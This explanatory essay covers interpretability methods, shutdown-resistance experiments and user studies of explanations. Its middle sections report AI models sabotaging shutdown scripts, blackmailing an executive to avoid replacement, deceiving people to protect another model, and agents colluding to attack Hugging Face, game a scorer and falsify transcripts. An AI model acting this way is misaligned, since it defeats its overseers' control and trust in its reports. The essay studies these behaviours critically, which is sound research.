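A perfect score would mean less if several different algorithms could get one. Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either.

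They found 85 circuits within this network that each computed the exclusive-or perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, the neurons in a circuit could stand for intermediate steps in about 536 ways, which gives 45,543 explanations in total. They also started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network where the steps might happen. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

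Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. Some of these explanations may differ only in a minor connection, so the totals may exaggerate how much the explanations really differ, but even two different algorithms with perfect scores are a problem.

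It isn't clear how far this problem applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations in networks they trained on several tasks at once, up to about four tasks, but language models do a great many. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in large models should show why. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate in their experiments.

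To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a map that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's steps. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the activity before swapping part of it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

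The proof's most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activity that produces it. Because the activity identifies the input, a complicated enough map can use it to look up the algorithm's answer and adjust the activity so that the network gives that answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the map performs.

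They then showed that a computer can learn such maps in practice. With complicated maps, an algorithm for the names task got 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. It also aligned with fully trained models too small to do the task. Pythia-410M begins to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map gave near-perfect scores throughout training. The scores from linear maps followed the model's progress more closely.

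Restricting researchers to linear maps helps only if networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes don't, and they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. They found it useful to test a map on names that were not in its training data, where its accuracy was low. Testing it on new sentences with the old names did not reveal this weakness.

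Another check is to run the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If an explanation scores as well on the untrained copy as on the trained one, the score is not evidence of what the trained model has learned. Joshi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues in which automated descriptions of a network's internal features could score well even on random structure.

### Why researchers continue

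These experiments would fail if most behaviours had redundant causes, but Mueller thinks that when several components produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up. Researchers can then measure each component's own effect, as in the top row of the table of removals and insertions. Self-repair only partly weakens this argument, because when Rushing and Nanda removed heads, a small but noticeable loss usually remained.

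Mueller argues that the causes a search misses may not be a random selection, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, a search that removes components one at a time would keep missing the same kinds of behaviour, however many prompts the researcher used.

Complete access to the network makes many of these problems easier to investigate. Geiger and colleagues point out that a neural network is a closed system in which an experimenter can observe and set every value. She can repeat a run exactly, remove an attention head, freeze its backup heads and then insert the removed head somewhere else. She still can't try every combination of components, but she can test a specific hypothesis in minutes.

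An explanation may also be good enough for its purpose without being the only one. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Joshi and colleagues think the standard for an explanation should depend on the task. Finding a group of internal values that together carry a concept may be enough to steer a model, but editing one fact requires separating it from neighbouring facts.

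Nanda and others go further and propose judging work on model internals by whether it succeeds at well-chosen practical tests. Joshi and colleagues accept that such work has produced useful results, including steering models to refuse requests and finding concepts inside a network that have helped chess grandmasters improve. They object that success on a test carries over to other situations only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail elsewhere. A company that wants fewer harmful replies to a fixed set of prompts can edit any circuit that achieves this and measure the result. To promise that the edit will withstand jailbreaks nobody has written yet, the company also needs evidence against the other circuits that fit its test prompts equally well.

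## Investigations of particular misbehaviour

In 2025, two groups of researchers ran what-if experiments to find out why some language models had disabled a program that was about to switch off their computer. They reworded the instructions and counted how often the models still disabled the program. The two groups' results were mostly compatible, but people still disagree about how much the results explain, because an instruction can stop a behaviour without showing what caused it.

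### The shutdown experiment

In the original experiment, from Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* (2025), each model solved simple maths problems on a computer, requesting them one at a time. After the third problem, a message warned that requesting the next one would shut the computer down. The model could make the request and allow the shutdown, or it could first tamper with the shutdown script, the short program that would carry it out. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs.

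Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run that included this instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without it.

Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that allows the shutdown can't finish its problems. Palisade responded with four clearer prompts and ran each one 200 times per model:

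1. Allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".
2. The same, with the shutdown set out as a condition under which the order to submit answers no longer applies.
3. The same as the first, with "IMPORTANT" and "YOU MUST" in capitals.
4. The same as the third, adding that this takes priority over "literally any other instruction".

Clearer prompts reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown script. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47 percent of runs despite a prompt that included the words "even if you have not completed the task".

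Palisade also tried moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions. This made the models disobey it more often, although OpenAI trains its models to give developers priority. Changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. A warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again", raised resistance substantially in every model tested.

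Palisade chose the wording of each prompt, so the wording caused these differences. The reason the last warning had an effect is less clear. It might appeal to something like a wish to survive, or make the situation read like a story about a machine that fights for its life. Palisade thinks the models probably recognised the situation as fictional.

### Stating the priority and removing the conflict

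The interpretability team at Google DeepMind built a similar environment. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports the team's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro over 1,000 runs of each version. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, but the team counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only looked at a file first.

Gemini failed to comply with shutdown in 93 percent of runs when it had no advance instruction about it. When the team warned it that a shutdown message might come and told it that it must comply, this fell to 16 percent. In the remaining failures, Gemini's written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The team then stated that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, and the failures stopped. They didn't return when the team also told Gemini that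 a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped.

In a separate test, the team used the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after Gemini had submitted its answers. This removed the conflict between the task and the shutdown, and Gemini complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of these versions. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6 percent.

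In the successful prompt, the team changed the priority of the instructions and also told Gemini to keep requesting problems. They added the second part because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, taking this to be the way to accept a shutdown, and the strict measure counted such runs as failures. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply rather than from settling which instruction came first.

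The team also used a language model to check how often Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The reasoning did so in 33 percent of failures with no advance warning and 89 percent of failures with one. As a share of all runs, however, failures with such reasoning fell from about 31 to 14 percent, so the higher rate among failures doesn't mean that the warning made Gemini more suspicious. The warning may have prevented most of the other failures.

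### Thirteen models

Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It reports that some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. According to Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn. AI sabotages shutdown to complete tasks*, eight of the thirteen models resisted at least once in 1,000 runs when they were not told to allow the shutdown, and six still resisted when they were.

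A participant in BlueDot's one-week research course published a small independent check of Palisade's result through BlueDot. With Palisade's code and an instruction in the system prompt to allow the shutdown, o4-mini resisted in 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of Palisade's 1,000 runs. The difference is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. With Google DeepMind's wording, o4-mini never resisted.

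| Model | Instruction about shutdown | Runs with resistance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | None | 79% | Palisade Research |
| codex-mini | Allow it, even with the task unfinished | 47% | Palisade Research |
| Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus | None, or allow it | 0% | Palisade Research |
| Grok 4 | None | 92.6% | Ukranews |
| Grok 4 | Allow it | 72% | Ukranews |
| Grok 4 | Allow it (in the system prompt) | 97% | Ukranews |
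| o4-mini | Allow it (in the system prompt) | 15% | BlueDot |
| o4-mini | Google DeepMind's priority wording | 0% | BlueDot |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 93% (strict measure) | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Allow it | 16% (strict measure) | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | Google DeepMind's priority wording | 0% (strict measure) | Google DeepMind |

The Grok 4 figures are easy to compare wrongly. Figures from Ukranews suggest that the 93 and 97 percent rates of shutdown resistance differ in both whether Grok 4 was told to allow the shutdown and where that instruction was placed. Giving the instruction lowered resistance by about 21 percentage points, and moving it to the system prompt then raised resistance by 25. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* describes the rise from 93 to 97 percent as the effect of stricter prompting.

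Google DeepMind's team also tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the prompts it had written itself. Together with the BlueDot result, this suggests that the two groups got different results mainly because they worded their prompts differently. It doesn't establish that Google DeepMind's wording would work on Grok 4, which the team didn't test. Resistance to shutdown also doesn't seem confined to maths problems on a computer. In a 2026 demonstration with a robot, Palisade Research found that telling the model to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it.

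### A fix and a cause

These experiments show that instructions have a large effect on shutdown resistance in this setting. In the same environment, Gemini went from almost always failing to comply to always complying when the instructions changed. Any report of a resistance rate should therefore include the prompt.

Google DeepMind's team concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. It regards the results as evidence of accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda. It accepts that the results don't rule out a mild preference against shutdown, but considers the environment too sensitive to wording to measure one.

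Palisade puts more weight on the disobedience itself. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports Palisade's argument that models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world, so developers can't rely on every prompt being clear. But Palisade also thinks the models resist mainly to complete their tasks, so the two groups' views are closer than headlines about a "survival drive" suggest.

A harder objection is that a fix can work whatever the cause was. Locking the stationery cupboard stops staff from taking supplies home, but doesn't reveal why they took them. One critic, replying to Google DeepMind's post, suggests that the models may resist shutdown because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, but give explicit instructions more weight. If so, a clear prompt would stop the resistance without removing the reasoning behind it, which might then lead to some other unwanted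 action that nobody had thought to forbid.

An invented example shows why the experiments can't rule this out. Suppose a model resists shutdown when its reasons to resist outweigh its reasons not to. An unfinished task adds 3 points in favour of resisting. A request to allow the shutdown subtracts 2, and a statement that the shutdown has priority subtracts 6. One model has no other motive, while a second also has a mild aversion to shutdown, which adds 1 point.

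| Situation | No aversion | Mild aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished task, no instruction | 3: resists | 4: resists |
| Unfinished task, request to allow it | 1: resists | 2: resists |
| Unfinished task, shutdown has priority | −3: complies | −2: complies |
| Finished task, request to shut down | −2: complies | −1: complies |
| No task, no instruction | 0: complies | 1: resists |

The two models behave identically in the first four situations, which correspond to the tests described so far. They differ only when there is neither a task to finish nor an instruction to obey. Even then, resisting shutdown would not prove an aversion to it, because a model might interpret an idle computer with a shutdown script as a puzzle.

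One of the Google DeepMind researchers answered the critic by distinguishing two tendencies. The narrow one is to resist a shutdown that would interrupt a task somebody has given the model. The general one is a tendency, produced by training, to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The researcher thinks the narrow tendency explains all the observations, so there is no need to assume the general one, though the experiment doesn't exclude it. This is a reasonable argument from simplicity. The critic replied that the narrow tendency is already the worry, since models will have many tasks that a shutdown would interrupt.

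A reader's comment on Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), a copy of Palisade's first report, offers another explanation. Developers train reasoning models on problems that a program can mark automatically, and the reader suspects that the models act as though such a program were always about to mark them. The reader therefore rewrote the prompt so that a model would earn points for allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never prevented the shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. Adding a line like Palisade's "never run again" warning made almost no difference; o4-mini resisted twice, and the other two models never did.

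The reader concluded that a model doesn't really have a survival instinct if it allows itself to be shut down whenever the task requires it. The zeros support the training explanation, but a mild aversion to shutdown would also produce them if the points for shutting down outweighed it. The reader had also adjusted the prompt by trial and error on o4-mini and codex-mini, so only the o3 result was a fresh test.

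### Threats without a conflicting goal

Some experiments separate a threat to the model from a threat to its task. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), each model managed email for an invented company. It read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one version, the model had instructions to serve American interests, which conflicted with the company's new direction. In another, it had no such instructions, and its replacement would have the same priorities.

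| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

No model blackmailed anyone in 100 runs when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict. The threat alone was enough to make some models resort to blackmail, but GPT-4.1 did so only when there was also a goal conflict. A single explanation of why models resist replacement would therefore be wrong about either GPT-4.1 or those other models.

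Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both sets of experiments. Google DeepMind's team told it that it would be wiped and replaced, and plainly instructed it to allow the shutdown. It complied in every run. Anthropic deliberately closed off honest ways of avoiding replacement, and Gemini blackmailed the executive in 78 percent of the runs with no conflicting goal. Its compliance under a clear order is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour without one.

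Even when a threat alone led to blackmail, the cause may not have been a wish to survive. In some runs, the model reasoned that its removal would harm the company, or doubted the claim that its replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes. Direct instructions again reduced the blackmail, from 96 to 37 percent when Claude Opus 4 was told not to use personal affairs as leverage and given two other prohibitions.

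The rates come from a scenario that Anthropic had revised repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave. Revising a scenario this way is good for discovering what misbehaviour is possible, but it doesn't show how often that misbehaviour would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in a real deployment. The comparisons between versions of the scenario are more informative than the rates, because every version shares the same contrived background.

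Later work has also tested models on tasks that conflict with avoiding a shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper from two Californian universities in which seven models had a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect the other model, some by deceiving people or disabling the shutdown. A drive to complete tasks can't explain this, because protecting the other model meant disobeying the task. A wish for their own survival can't explain it either, at least not directly. Repeating the test with an ordinary program in place of the other model would help show whether it matters that the thing at risk is a model. In its 2026 simulations of newer models, Anthropic also counts disobeying a user to protect another model as misalignment.

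### When a model writes that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, in which case the test result is too reassuring. Anthropic looked for signs of this by adding an instruction to the blackmail scenario that Claude Opus 4 should consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

The model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4 percent of 500 runs and that it was an evaluation in 64.8 percent. In the rest, it didn't commit to either. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it called the situation real, but only 6.5 percent of those where it called it an evaluation.

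The gap of almost 49 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it is only an observed difference. The model produced the verdict itself, so the reasoning it wrote beforehand may be a confounder. That reasoning may have been mostly about how conveniently the emails fitted together in one run, and about how little time was left before the replacement in another.

Suppose the model commits blackmail in 60 percent of the runs where it dwells on the deadline and 5 percent of the others, regardless of whether it concludes that it is being tested. If it dwells on the deadline in 91 percent of the runs where it concludes the situation is real and 3 percent of those where it concludes it is being evaluated, the blackmail rates will be about 55 and 7 percent. The records would then look almost the same even though the model's conclusion about being tested had no effect.

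The blackmail rate is about 8.5 times as high in the "real" runs, so any single yes-or-no factor that explained the whole gap would have to be at least 8.5 times as common in those runs as in the others. In many studies, that would make confounding an unlikely explanation, but less so here, because the text before the verdict contains the argument for it, and opposite verdicts usually have very different arguments behind them.

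What a model writes about a test may also differ from whatever inside the network affects its behaviour, so Anthropic says it can't be sure of its conclusions. One of them is that models may simply assume a situation is real unless someone raises the question. But without the notice, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 86 or 96 percent of runs, depending on whether it had a conflicting goal. If it had simply been assuming the situation was real, the rate might have been similar in the runs where it said it was real, but in those runs the rate was 55 percent.

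The notice's effect can be estimated because Anthropic decided when to include it. The reported figures imply about 80 cases of blackmail in the runs where the model reached a verdict. The overall rate with the notice was therefore between about 16 percent, if none of the remaining runs involved blackmail, and about 30 percent, if all of them did. This means the notice reduced the blackmail rate by at least 56 percentage points. It may have raised the possibility of a test, or made the model think for longer before acting.

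An experimenter could measure the effect of the verdict itself by inserting a randomly chosen verdict, "real" or "evaluation", into the model's reasoning, or by resampling the reasoning from just before the verdict.

She could also leave the prompt unchanged and use steering or activation patching to alter the internal activity that accompanies the model's recognition of a test. She would need a control, just as she needs paraphrases as a control when she changes a prompt. Suppose the blackmail rate rises from 10 to 40 percent when she suppresses a pattern linked to being tested. If suppressing an unrelated pattern of the same strength raises the rate to 35 percent, most of the rise comes from disturbing the network. If the rate stays at 10 percent, she has much better evidence that the first pattern matters, though that pattern might also represent general suspicion of the people in the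 emails.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its 2026 tests of whether models sabotage research. If a newer model sabotages research less often in the tests, it may be safer, or it may be better at recognising that it is being tested.

### Reasons read from the logs of a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research spent six days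 at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour.

The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They concluded that many agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. By their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some also falsified parts of their own transcripts, and in the cases the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people.

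All of these conclusions rest on reading logs. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't put it back in the same situation with one thing changed. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't run it either. The investigators used another model from the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse the transcripts. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's separate report.

In some respects, the logs are still good evidence of the agents' motives. The agents wrote their reasoning as they acted, and their actions often matched it. For example, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores but would give other agents useful information. That is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own task.

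However, the similar reasons given by 700 agents are not 700 independent confirmations, because the agents read the same messages and picked up the same beliefs, including a false one. Many thought that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents already had answers that it would have accepted. If they had known this, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face, although they would presumably still have cheated. This inference is persuasive, but nobody has tested it by telling the agents how the scorer worked and rerunning the evaluation.

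The transcripts also do not establish that the message board caused the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in, but the transcripts cover only agents that used the board at some point, so there is no group without it for comparison. The impossible tasks are a possible confounder, because agents given them were especially likely to look for ways to cheat, which is how they found the board. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to repair the tasks while leaving the board in place, and block the board while leaving the tasks impossible.

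On 12 July, many agents' runs ended at about the same time, for reasons the investigators don't know, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The runs that ended included those of all the central coordinators METR had identified. The event resembles a natural experiment, but it doesn't show whether the attack depended on the coordinators, because many ordinary participants disappeared at the same time and the attack had also failed to produce useful information about the scorer. METR attributes the decline to both the lost runs and the lack of results.

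Removing one coordinator earlier might have changed little. That agent sent close to 20 percent of all assignments on the board on 9 July, but only about 5 percent by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. They may have been ready to take over its work sooner, like backup components in a network, but this can't be determined from the logs.

METR also thinks the agents together reached milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, though it notes that the difficulty of some of these milestones is hard to judge without further experiments. The claim is strongest for experiments that destroyed an agent's own run, since an agent working alone would have had nobody to pass the result to.

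About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. The falsified records concern actions and their results, and the agents under investigation showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, so the falsification is a bigger problem for reconstructing events than for understanding motives. The investigators also used other AI agents to read most of the material, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

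One agent refused to take part. A discussion of the investigation, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious. The refusal is encouraging, but we can't tell from the log whether it depended on the messages the agent had read, its task or a random draw. To find out, an investigator would need access to the model to resample from the same point with and without a particular message.

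METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation should answer both questions, among others, and acknowledges that it could take weeks or months.

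Experiments on the whole group would be especially demanding. Because the agents influence one another, 1,200 agents sharing one board are closer to a single observation than to 1,200 independent ones. Comparing the attack rate with and without the board would require repeating the entire evaluation several times under each condition, in an environment where the agents could do no harm.

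## Studies with human reviewers

A correct what-if explanation can still leave its reader unable to predict what the system will do next. Researchers test this by showing volunteers explanations of a system's decisions, then measuring how well they can do tasks such as predicting further decisions or planning a successful second application. Many studies also ask volunteers how satisfied they are, which doesn't measure whether they can do these tasks.

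For years, few people who designed explanation methods tested them on users. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21 percent of the papers included any user testing, and about 7 percent tested the specific properties of the method they proposed. At the time, there were over 100 methods for generating these explanations. In 2025, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, put the number at over 350. More user studies have appeared too, but in 2024 VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, cited a survey that found only a handful involving counterfactuals. These figures don't show whether the share of methods tested on people has risen since 2021.

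### Predicting an app's decisions

Warren and colleagues recruited 127 people online to try SafeLimit, a simulated app that calculates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five facts: units drunk, time spent drinking, body weight, gender and whether the stomach is full.

Participants first guessed the app's verdict in 40 cases and saw the correct verdict after each guess. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, for example that John is over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group saw only the verdict. Everybody then guessed the verdicts in 40 new cases with no feedback or explanations.

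| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half the people in the cases were over the limit, so guessing at random would score about 50 percent. The counterfactual group beat the control group by 4.6 percentage points, or about four more correct answers in 80. Its lead over the causal group could easily be due to chance, but its members gave clearly higher ratings for satisfaction and trust. A company that chose between the two kinds of explanation by customer ratings would therefore pick the counterfactual one, without good evidence that it taught people more.

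With practice, people's accuracy improved from the first 40 cases to the second 40 for gender and stomach fullness, but not for units, weight or time, whichever explanation they had seen. This may be because gender and stomach fullness had only two possible values, while drinking time had 60. Warren and colleagues suggest that a loan applicant might find it easier to understand that her credit score must go from "bad" to "good" than that it must rise from 3.4 to 4.6. But the simpler advice wouldn't tell her how much her score has to rise.

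### Noticing when the system is wrong

Reviewers mainly look for a system's mistakes, and the evidence for that task is less encouraging. Celar (2023), in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, ran four experiments with 731 people, on alcohol and driving and on a less familiar subject, chemical safety. When participants made their own decisions, they tended to be more accurate with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, but only if the system's decisions were correct.

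One possible reason is that a counterfactual explanation of a wrong decision accurately describes a wrong rule. Someone who doesn't already know the right answer has nothing to check the decision against.

Warren and colleagues also describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. Explanations that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative helped people identify the factor behind the advice and made them feel they understood the app better. But people who saw these explanations predicted the app's advice no better than people who had no explanation, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

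Showing people which features matter most can have a similar drawback. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which such explanations helped people predict a model's output but made them worse at detecting its mistakes.

However, in one experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people were better at spotting unfairness in particular cases when the explanation showed how the input would have to change for the decision to change. Unfairness may be easier to spot than a wrong insulin dose, because most people already have a view on whether race, say, should affect a decision.

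### Planning a second application

Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether counterfactual explanations are the best way to help someone get a different decision next time. Participants played careers advisers to students whose internship applications had failed. A simple model had scored each student on four skills, rated from zero to five stars. The adviser could choose up to four courses over three semesters, each worth one extra star. The adviser saw the nearest profile that the model would have accepted for some students, and a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the "reason codes" used in credit scoring, for others.

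The students also needed the internship soon because they were struggling to pay their rent. The model didn't take this into account and had no information about the course timetable. In half the tasks, a student could follow the explanation in two semesters. In the other half, following it took three, although a different choice of courses would have worked in two.

The table shows two experiments, each with 100 people. The second replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart of how much each skill mattered.

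| Experiment | Explanation | Students accepted | Semesters, convenient timetable | Semesters, awkward timetable | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1 | Ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2 | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2 | Ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |

The acceptance rates were about the same within each experiment. Successful plans took either two or three semesters. With the awkward timetable, about nine in ten of the successful plans based on a counterfactual took three, compared with about half of those based on a list. Most participants simply followed the counterfactual. With the list, they had to work out their own plan, and they paid more attention to the timetable.

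Three-quarters of participants still preferred the counterfactual, often because it was specific. Upadhyay and colleagues showed both explanations without a timetable when they asked for this preference, so nothing on the screen reminded participants of the delays. In a third experiment, participants saw two counterfactuals instead of one. More students were accepted than with the ranked list, but the plans were still slower when the timetable was awkward.

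Upadhyay and colleagues designed the timetable to conflict with the advice, so the experiment shows that counterfactual advice can backfire but not how often it does. They were following up on a concern from Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan in 2020 that the best course of action may depend on circumstances missing from the data. A bank might tell an applicant to earn $10,000 more without knowing that she can't work more shifts because she has to look after her children. She might find it much easier to use less of her credit limit by paying for some things with a debit card.

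Barocas and colleagues also pointed out that the advice often assumes features are independent. But an applicant who changes jobs to earn more also loses her years with her current employer, which may have counted in her favour. The data don't show how hard a change is, either. The distance formula that Wachter and colleagues use reflects how much incomes vary among applicants, which is a poor guide to whether this applicant can raise hers.

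The advice also assumes that the model will stay the same until she reapplies, although the bank may retrain it. It assumes that if £45,000 is enough, £50,000 must be too, and that the only possible outcomes are yes and no, when a lender might also approve the loan at a higher interest rate.

### How much to show

Giving a range instead of a single value can keep an explanation from implying that more is always better. In an example from VanNostrand and colleagues, one version of an explanation gives an income of $854 and another gives a range of $412 to $1,013. An application is certain to succeed if every feature falls within its stated range.

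In one experiment, 252 people saw explanations of a four-feature loan model that gave either ranges or single values. They answered 12 questions about which change would get an application approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an accepted application was most likely to lead to rejection if changed. People who saw ranges answered an average of 9.24 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. They also rated their own understanding higher, at 18.3 out of 25 compared with 13.5. In this experiment, people who felt they understood more did tend to score higher.

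The gap is large, but ranges contain more of the information needed to answer the questions. Someone who knows only that $854 is enough has to guess whether $900 is too. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 said they relied on how close an application was to those values, though closeness doesn't guarantee success. The format of the explanation (table, sentence or number line) made no clear difference to understanding, but people answered faster with number lines, taking about six minutes compared with eight for sentences.

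Showing several counterfactuals also seems to help. Bove and colleagues found that it improved both measured and self-reported understanding of loan decisions, according to VanNostrand and colleagues.

There is less evidence about the number of features. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which people seemed to prefer explanations that changed three or four features, but that doesn't show they understood those explanations best. In another study they cite, making a system's rules more complicated slowed people down and made the task feel harder, but had little effect on their accuracy. These studies are a poor guide to how people would cope with the 200 interactions that a method like ProxySPEX can report for a single input.

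People can run their own what-if tests instead of reading a long list. Hoque and Mueller (2021) built *Outcome-Explorer*, an interface that displays a model as a causal diagram, so that a user can change one value and watch the others respond. In a study of 18 people without specialist knowledge, participants made 47 percent fewer changes to variables that had no effect on the outcome when they used the diagram than when they used SHAP. This suggests that they learned which variables mattered, but not that they could have found a fault. The diagram was also an accurate picture of the model because the predictions came from it, but an ordinary neural network has no such diagram.

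### Which cause people name

When several things contributed to an outcome, people rarely list them all. Psychologists have found that people tend to pick out something abnormal, or something a person could have controlled, over background conditions that were just as necessary. Halpern's formal definition of cause includes a similar preference through its assumptions about what normally happens.

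Suppose an agent deleted a customer's files because it saw a budget warning and had permission to delete files. If either had been missing, the files would have survived. A reviewer will probably name the warning as the cause, because it was unusual and the agent always has the permission. If she is thinking about responsibility, she may name the employee who granted the permission. Withdrawing the permission would also prevent deletions unrelated to budget warnings, so the first cause that comes to mind may not be the best one to fix.

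The wording of a question also affects how people answer it. Warren and colleagues report that when people imagine how an outcome could have been avoided, they tend to undo causes that were necessary for it, but when they explain the outcome, they may give causes that were only sufficient. If an agent has two instructions that are each enough to make it delete a folder, either one reasonably explains the deletion, but removing only one would not have prevented it. People also rarely think of changing continuous quantities, such as speed or time, when they imagine how an accident could have been avoided. A reviewer may therefore overlook a setting such as temperature unless somebody suggests it.

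### Feeling informed and knowing the causes

Philosophers distinguish the feeling of understanding something from actually understanding it, which requires true beliefs about its causes and the ability to apply those beliefs to similar cases. Satisfaction ratings measure the feeling, while asking reviewers to predict new cases comes closer to testing whether they understand.

By Woodward's standard, a counterfactual explanation always gives some true causal information. If changing the applicant's income reverses the decision, income is a cause. If the decision reverses only when income and marital status both change, the two can count as one cause. The standard is lenient, because an irrelevant field that the search happened to change would also count as part of the cause. Halpern's condition against irrelevant facts would exclude that field.

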